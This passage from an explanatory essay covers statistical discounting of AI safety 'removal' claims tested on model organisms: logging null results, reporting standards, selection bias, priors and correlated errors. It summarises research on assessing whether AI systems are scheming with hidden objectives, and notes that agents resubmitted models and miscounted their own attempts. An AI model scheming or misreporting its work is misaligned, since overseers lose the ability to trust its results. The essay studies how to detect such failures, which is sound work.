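Scher thought that automated researchers might be able to read thousands of null results, far more than a person could. Automated research also makes null results much easier to record. Chen and colleagues' agents had to send every model to a separate program for scoring, so the search automatically produced a record of 1,601 methods. By contrast, Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues needed about 11 hours per study to extract the registered hypotheses and find their results.

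But a complete log doesn't settle what counts as one attempt. Resubmitting the same model, as some of Chen's agents did, involves only one method but gives it another chance to score well by luck. Near-identical variants appear as separate entries but amount to fewer independent attempts. An agent might also test its model on its own copy of the prompts, which the scoring program wouldn't record, and the log of one session would omit other sessions that the researchers ran and discarded. Asking the agent for a tally doesn't help much, because Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents' own counts are unreliable.

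These ambiguities affect corrected significance thresholds much more than estimates of score inflation. Suppose a log has 600 lines, and one reader counts 600 attempts while another groups similar variants and counts 20. Their Bonferroni significance thresholds are about 0.00008 and 0.0025, a thirtyfold difference. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, their estimates of the inflation are about 6.2 and 3.7 points, less than a twofold difference.

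Publishing the log is therefore better than publishing a total. If the log covers every session and includes the model's score on each prompt, readers can estimate the effective number of attempts themselves. Navaie also recommends publishing hashes of the main files, which would expose later changes to the log but not a session that the team never logged.

### Who could require reporting

Navaie doesn't expect any laboratory to adopt the code on its own, because it would take on a burden that its competitors did not. Navaie therefore proposes that conferences, journals, funders and regulators require it. A trial with one of these bodies, or with a laboratory, is the last of four planned stages of validation, so there is no evidence yet that the code improves research.

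Navaie compared the new code with three existing frameworks: the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In that comparison, only the new code makes reporting null results compulsory.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, comes closer. It sets out what AI companies should disclose when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For full credit, a company must state how many runs its scores are based on. It must also give results under alternative test conditions, or explain why it has none, and state what findings would overturn its conclusions and whether it preregistered these criteria. An independent third party can vouch for details too hazardous to publish.

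The standard is voluntary and has no item for discarded safety methods. It also deals with tests for dangerous abilities, where a company should search hard for the highest score, so McCaslin and colleagues expect the maximum to be among the most informative figures. In a removal study, though, picking the best score inflates the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three company reports with the standard, but all three predate it, so the comparison can't show whether companies follow it.

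Conferences and journals are in the best position to ask for a log of attempts. Navaie notes that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, already has a programme that requires code, data and settings, but teams can supply all of these for only the version that worked. A conference could refuse to consider a removal claim without a log. This would give it an advantage over the FDA, which has to chase sponsors after their trials have ended. To catch teams that submit incomplete records, the conference could audit a random sample of papers, as Navaie suggests, and use a lottery to choose which safety claims an independent team must test.

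Funders could withhold the last part of a grant until the team files its log. US law already allows the government to withhold grants from trial sponsors who fail to report. Navaie also wants funders to spend 5–10% of their safety-research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. This would help smaller groups, which might otherwise struggle to afford extra checks.

A laboratory can require logs from its own staff without waiting for anyone else, and it can have its computers record every run automatically. Regulators could also require logs for work that is never submitted to a conference, such as an internal test that a company cites when it releases a model. Navaie proposes adding research requirements to the EU's codes of practice and government purchasing rules, but expects regulation to move too slowly to be the starting point.

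## One removal claim discounted step by step

Few teams publish a log of their attempts, so readers usually have to discount a claim using incomplete information. In this invented example, a paper reports that a removal method cut misbehaviour from 80% to 5% on one public organism. The team collected answers to 500 prompts before treatment and 500 after, trained with one seed, and didn't say how many attempts it made. We assume that the treated model still gives coherent answers and that the scoring is sound, because the corrections below wouldn't detect a problem with either.

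### Allowing for undisclosed attempts

The reported fall is 75 points, and the choice of prompts gives it a standard error of 2.0 points. If results also vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier examples, the 95% interval runs from 68 to 82. (A rate of 80% can't fall by 82 points, so the bell curve is only an approximation here.)

If every variant the team tried was useless, each score would still have a standard error of 3.5 points. Multiplying this error by the expected maximum gives the fall expected from luck.

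| Attempts | Fall expected from luck alone, in points | Reported fall minus luck, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 68.5 |
| 150 | 9.3 | 65.7 |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 63.7 |

Selection noise alone can't explain this result. A team would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ attempts to expect a 75-point fall by luck. Even if training runs varied by 10 points instead of 3, the best of 150 useless variants would show a fall of only about 27 points.

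As before, subtracting the full 9 points is too harsh if the method really works. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) derives an exact formula for the bias in the best of several treatments. In their model, the bias disappears when the observed effect is large enough or the noise is small enough.

### Allowing for other organisms

The reader probably wants to know what the method would do on other organisms. Suppose its effect varies between organisms with a standard deviation, τ, of 25 points, as Africa and Mani's results suggest. By the variance formula for an average effect, differences between organisms then account for 98% of the variance, and the prompts for less than 1%.

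Allowing for other organisms widens the 95% interval for the average effect from 7 points either side of the estimate to about 50. After subtracting 9 points for luck across 150 attempts, the estimate is 66, so the interval runs from 16 points to 80, the maximum possible fall. The correction for luck lowers the bottom of the interval by 9 points, and allowing for other organisms lowers it by another 42.

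The interval for one new organism is even wider, about 66 ± 70 points, so the method could make the next organism slightly worse.

### The probability that it works on a new organism

These intervals treat every average effect as equally plausible before the study. A reader who has seen many methods disappoint can instead use a sceptical prior, which assumes that large effects are unlikely. *Meta-analysis of randomized phase II trials to inform subsequent phase III decisions* suggests this to limit optimism about early drug trials, and describes setting the prior so that the hoped-for effect has only a small chance, say 5%.

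Suppose the hoped-for effect is an average fall of 30 points. A sceptical prior can be a normal distribution centred at zero with a standard deviation of 18 points, which gives a 5% chance of a larger fall. A favourable prior can have the same spread but be centred at 30, which gives a 5% chance that the average effect is below zero.

The posterior estimate of the average effect is a weighted average of the prior's centre and the reported result. The weight on the result is

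ω² / (ω² + τ² + s²)

where ω is the prior's standard deviation and s is the standard error from prompts and training. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) gives the same formula for a simpler case with its centre at zero. Here the weight is 0.34. The sceptical reader's estimate is 0.34 × 75, or about 26 points, and the favourable reader's is 30 + 0.34 × 45, or about 45. Both calculations start from 75, not 66, because subtracting luck as well would usually count the selection twice.

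A method counts as working on an organism here if it removes at least a quarter of the misbehaviour, which is 20 points. The effect on a new organism has a standard deviation of 29 points around each reader's estimate. The probability that the method works on a new organism is therefore 58% under the sceptical prior and 81% under the favourable one, up from 26% and 63% before the study. If working means removing at least half the misbehaviour, the post-study probabilities fall to 31% and 57%.

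These figures apply to a new organism only if it resembles those the priors and τ describe. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* likewise notes that medical predictions hold for a new study only if it is similar enough to the existing ones.

### The same steps for a small effect

Suppose another invented paper reports a fall from 20% to 14%, again with 500 prompts before and after, one seed and no count of attempts. If we count only the variation between prompts, the p-value is 0.011, and the fall stays significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to four attempts. Adding the variation between training runs widens the interval to about −1 to 13 points, so the fall is no longer significant even if the team made only one attempt.

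Luck can add as many points as before, because a rate of 20% has the same standard error as a rate of 80%. The best of 150 useless variants should show a fall of about 9 points, and the best of about 15 should show the 6 points that the paper reports.

The differences between organisms are smaller in percentage points, because a rate that starts at 20% can't fall by more than 20 points. Scaling everything to the lower starting rate reduces τ to about 6 points, the hoped-for average effect to 7.5 and the smallest fall that counts as working to 5.

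| | 80% to 5% | 20% to 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fall | 75 points | 6 points |
| Fall expected from luck in the best of 150 useless variants | 9 points | 9 points |
| Width that differences between organisms add to each side of the interval | 42 points | 7 points |
| Probability of working on a new organism, sceptical prior | 58% (26% before the study) | 33% (26% before) |
| Probability of working on a new organism, favourable prior | 81% (63% before) | 61% (63% before) |

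The choice of organism matters far more than the number of attempts for the large effect. For the small effect, the number of attempts matters slightly more, and the margin grows if the method does little on any organism. With τ at 3 points, as Africa and Mani's results imply for one such method, differences between organisms add only 2 points to each side.

The small result slightly lowers the favourable reader's probability, because that reader expected an average fall of 7.5 points and the paper reported 6.

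### A fresh test on five unseen organisms

Suppose each team freezes its method, applies it once to five organisms built by other groups, and reports all five results. In both cases, the average fall is two-thirds of the original, or 50 points for the large claim and 4 for the small one. These results need no correction for selection, so the table uses them instead of the original papers' figures.

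| | 80% to 5% | 20% to 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall on the five organisms | 50 points | 4 points |
| 95% interval for the average effect | 28 to 72 points | −2 to 10 points |
| Probability of working on a new organism, sceptical prior | 73% | 36% |
| Probability of working on a new organism, favourable prior | 82% | 51% |

For the large claim, the test narrows the gap between the two readers' probabilities from 23 percentage points after the original paper to 9. A disappointing result, such as an average fall of 10 points, would have changed both their minds, leaving their probabilities at 32% and 43%.

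The test's interval still includes zero, so the test doesn't settle the small claim. A team would need nearly 30 organisms for an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 4 points.

Five organisms also give little information about how much the effect varies. The table takes τ from other studies. If the team instead estimated it from these five results and again got 25 points, the interval for the large claim would widen to 19 to 81. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes a standard formula for predicting the effect in one new study. With five organisms, it gives an interval of 87 points either side of 50, which rules out almost nothing. The formula requires at least three organisms.

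Testing the method on more organisms would help only up to a point. Even if the reader knew that the average fall was exactly 50 points, the method would have an 88% chance of working on the next organism.

### Counting the same selection twice

Double discounting means penalising a result twice for the same selection, once with a correction for multiple attempts and again with a sceptical prior. Suppose a reader of the small claim subtracts 9 points for 150 attempts, which leaves −3, and then applies the sceptical prior. The probability that the method works on a new organism falls to 21%, lower than the 26% before the study. If the attempts were 150 unrelated methods, this drop makes no sense, because the failure of the other 149 is no evidence against this one.

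The prior is enough in that case because it already accounts for luck. Under this prior, most methods do little, so a high score is probably partly due to chance, and the estimated fall shrinks from 6 points to 1.7. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (2010) gives an example from genetics, in which the most active genes were picked from about 6,000. A suitable prior shrank one gene's score from 5.29 to 4.11, with no further correction for the number of genes compared. Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, argue more generally that once a posterior takes the other tests into account, no further adjustment for them is needed.

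But a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally likely, shrinks nothing, so it doesn't correct for selection. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, simulated 100,000 effects and picked out the 932 that looked most interesting. The 95% intervals contained the true effect for only 65% of these with a flat prior, compared with 95% with the correct prior.

A prior is also not enough if the team reran one method until it looked good. Yekutieli gives the example of students whose true ability averages 0, and who go to college if they score above 0 on a noisy test. If each student takes the test once, the best estimate of ability for a student who scored 1 is 0.5, and admitting only those who passed doesn't change that estimate. If each student could resit until they passed and you saw only the passing score, the best estimate would be 0.10.

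Retraining one method with new seeds gives that method several chances to pass, whereas trying 150 different methods once each gives each method only one. If the small claim were the best of eight runs of one method, the sceptical reader's probability would be about 26%, the same as before the study.

Variants of one method fall in between, because their true effects are related. Lu and Deng consider ten treatments whose true effects are partly shared, with noise twice as large as the spread of those effects. If the best one scores 3.25, a reader who ignores that it was picked as the best of ten estimates its true effect at 0.65, while the exact estimate is 0.40. Readers could tell from the other nine scores whether the whole group tends to do badly, which is another reason for teams to publish them.

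The way to avoid double discounting is to decide what each discount is for:

- If the attempts were unrelated methods, apply an informative prior to the reported result and leave it at that.
- If they were repeated runs of one method, correct the result for the number of runs, then apply the prior.
- Base the prior on how often methods of this kind would pass one planned test. A prior based on how often published claims hold up already includes the selection.

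The same mistake is easy to make with Ioannidis's formula. A reader who has already set the bias at 0.3 might also lower the share of working methods from one in five to one in ten, because so many published successes turn out to be false. That cuts the probability that a success is real from 39% to 22%.

Epidemiologists face a similar choice when someone reports a cluster of cancer cases, since nobody reports the many places without one. *Bayesian versus frequentist statistical inference for investigating a one-off cancer cluster* describes a cluster in an Australian city with a factory that produces benzene. Correcting for about 50 similar cities gives a p-value of 0.028, but correcting for all 647 local government areas gives 0.304. The article suggests that a prior could account for these unreported comparisons instead.

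A reader often won't know which kind of search a team did. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, recommend correcting for selection by default, because it isn't always clear whether a case resembles many students or one student resitting. The reader can also do both calculations and see whether the difference matters. For the large claim, the sceptical reader's probability is 58% if the attempts were different methods and about 56% if they were eight runs of one method.

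### Several studies of one organism

Suppose four more groups test the 80%-to-5% method on the same public organism, and each also finds a 75-point fall. The extra studies make it very unlikely that the first result came from luck or a coding mistake. But all five results depend on how that one organism responds to the method, so the sceptical reader's probability for a new organism stays at about 58%. If the five 75-point falls had come from five different organisms, that probability would have risen to 90%.

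Studies that reuse a testbed can share its errors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a testbed's scoring is so flawed that every method appears to succeed. If the scoring is sound, every working method passes and 5% of useless ones do. If one method in five works, a first success raises the probability that the method works from 20% to 63%, and a second raises it to 71%. Another eight successes add less than half a percentage point, because flawed scoring would produce them whether or not the method works. A reader who treated the ten studies as independent would be almost certain that the method works.

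*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) makes this argument about safety research as a whole. It discusses plans to have AI agents do most alignment research. Developers would combine many results into an overall assessment of whether the next AI system is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. In the paper's example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the system isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, they suggest that the risk is low. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, the risk is much higher than it looks. The overall assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper is right about its own evidence.

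Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared error. AI agents may have the same weights and training data, human reviewers may have the same biases, and studies may rely on the same assumptions and methods. All three can affect work on a public organism. Five groups might use the same AI model to write their code, the same model to grade answers and the same eight questions. Even with different methods, their results wouldn't be independent if one scoring error could affect them all.

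Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how conclusions depend on each other and on shared assumptions. In the scoring example, "the scoring is sound" would be one node connected to all ten studies. This works only for dependencies that somebody has noticed, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that others will remain unknown. Reading only a few key papers would simplify the problem, but the assessment would depend on the judgement of whoever chose them.

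Their paper makes an argument and doesn't measure how strongly errors are correlated in practice. Chen and colleagues cite it when they limit their claims to failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the related concern that safety methods may fail in the same circumstances, and recommends prioritising methods whose failures are unlikely to coincide with those of the leading methods.

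A group that wants to add evidence about a method should therefore change as much of the study as it can, starting with the organism and the scoring. Repeating a study on the same organism is still useful when the effect is small or the claim is only about that organism. If five unselected studies each found a 6-point fall on one organism, the interval for that organism would be about 3 to 9 points.

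### Different decisions need different thresholds

Whether 58% is high enough depends on what the reader plans to do. Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes a rule from Pauker and Kassirer, which compares the expected results of treating and not treating. Let B be the net benefit of acting if the method works, and H the net harm of acting if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, so the probability p must exceed

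1 / (1 + B/H)

Suppose a developer is considering replacing another safeguard with the method on a model it will release. If relying on a useless method would do 19 times as much harm as relying on a working one would do good, the method must be at least 95% likely to work to justify the switch. The large claim doesn't reach 95% under either prior, even after the successful test on five organisms.

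For a funder considering a follow-up study, the main harm is a wasted grant. If a successful study would be worth nine times what a failed one would waste, the threshold is a 10% chance of success. Some funders accept such odds. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, said in 2016 that it was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail. Its *Hits-Based Giving* treats a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as equal to the certainty of preventing 500.

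Both claims pass the 10% threshold, but both methods already passed it before anyone had tested them, when even the sceptical reader put the probability at 26%. A funder with a limited budget therefore also has to compare the methods with each other. The large claim is the better candidate because its probability is higher under both priors.

The discount may not matter if the only question is which method to choose. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared corrections for experiments in which a manager adopts the best of several options. Uncorrected scores worked best for choosing an option, which depends only on the ranking. To decide whether the winner justifies its cost, the manager needs an accurate estimate of its effect. The uncorrected estimate had the least bias when the options differed greatly. When they were similar, using one part of the data to choose the winner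 and another to estimate its effect worked better.

In *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, Greenland and Hofman (2019) argue that every conclusion depends on a judgement about how much harm errors would do. Even saying that more research is needed assumes that the research would be worth its cost. They think the Bonferroni correction suits only cases where true effects are rare and false successes do far more harm than missed ones.

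They also advise asking who gains and who loses from a choice of method. A company that deploys a safety method early benefits from releasing its model sooner, while its users may bear much of the harm if the method fails. If the company leaves that harm out of H, its threshold will be too low.
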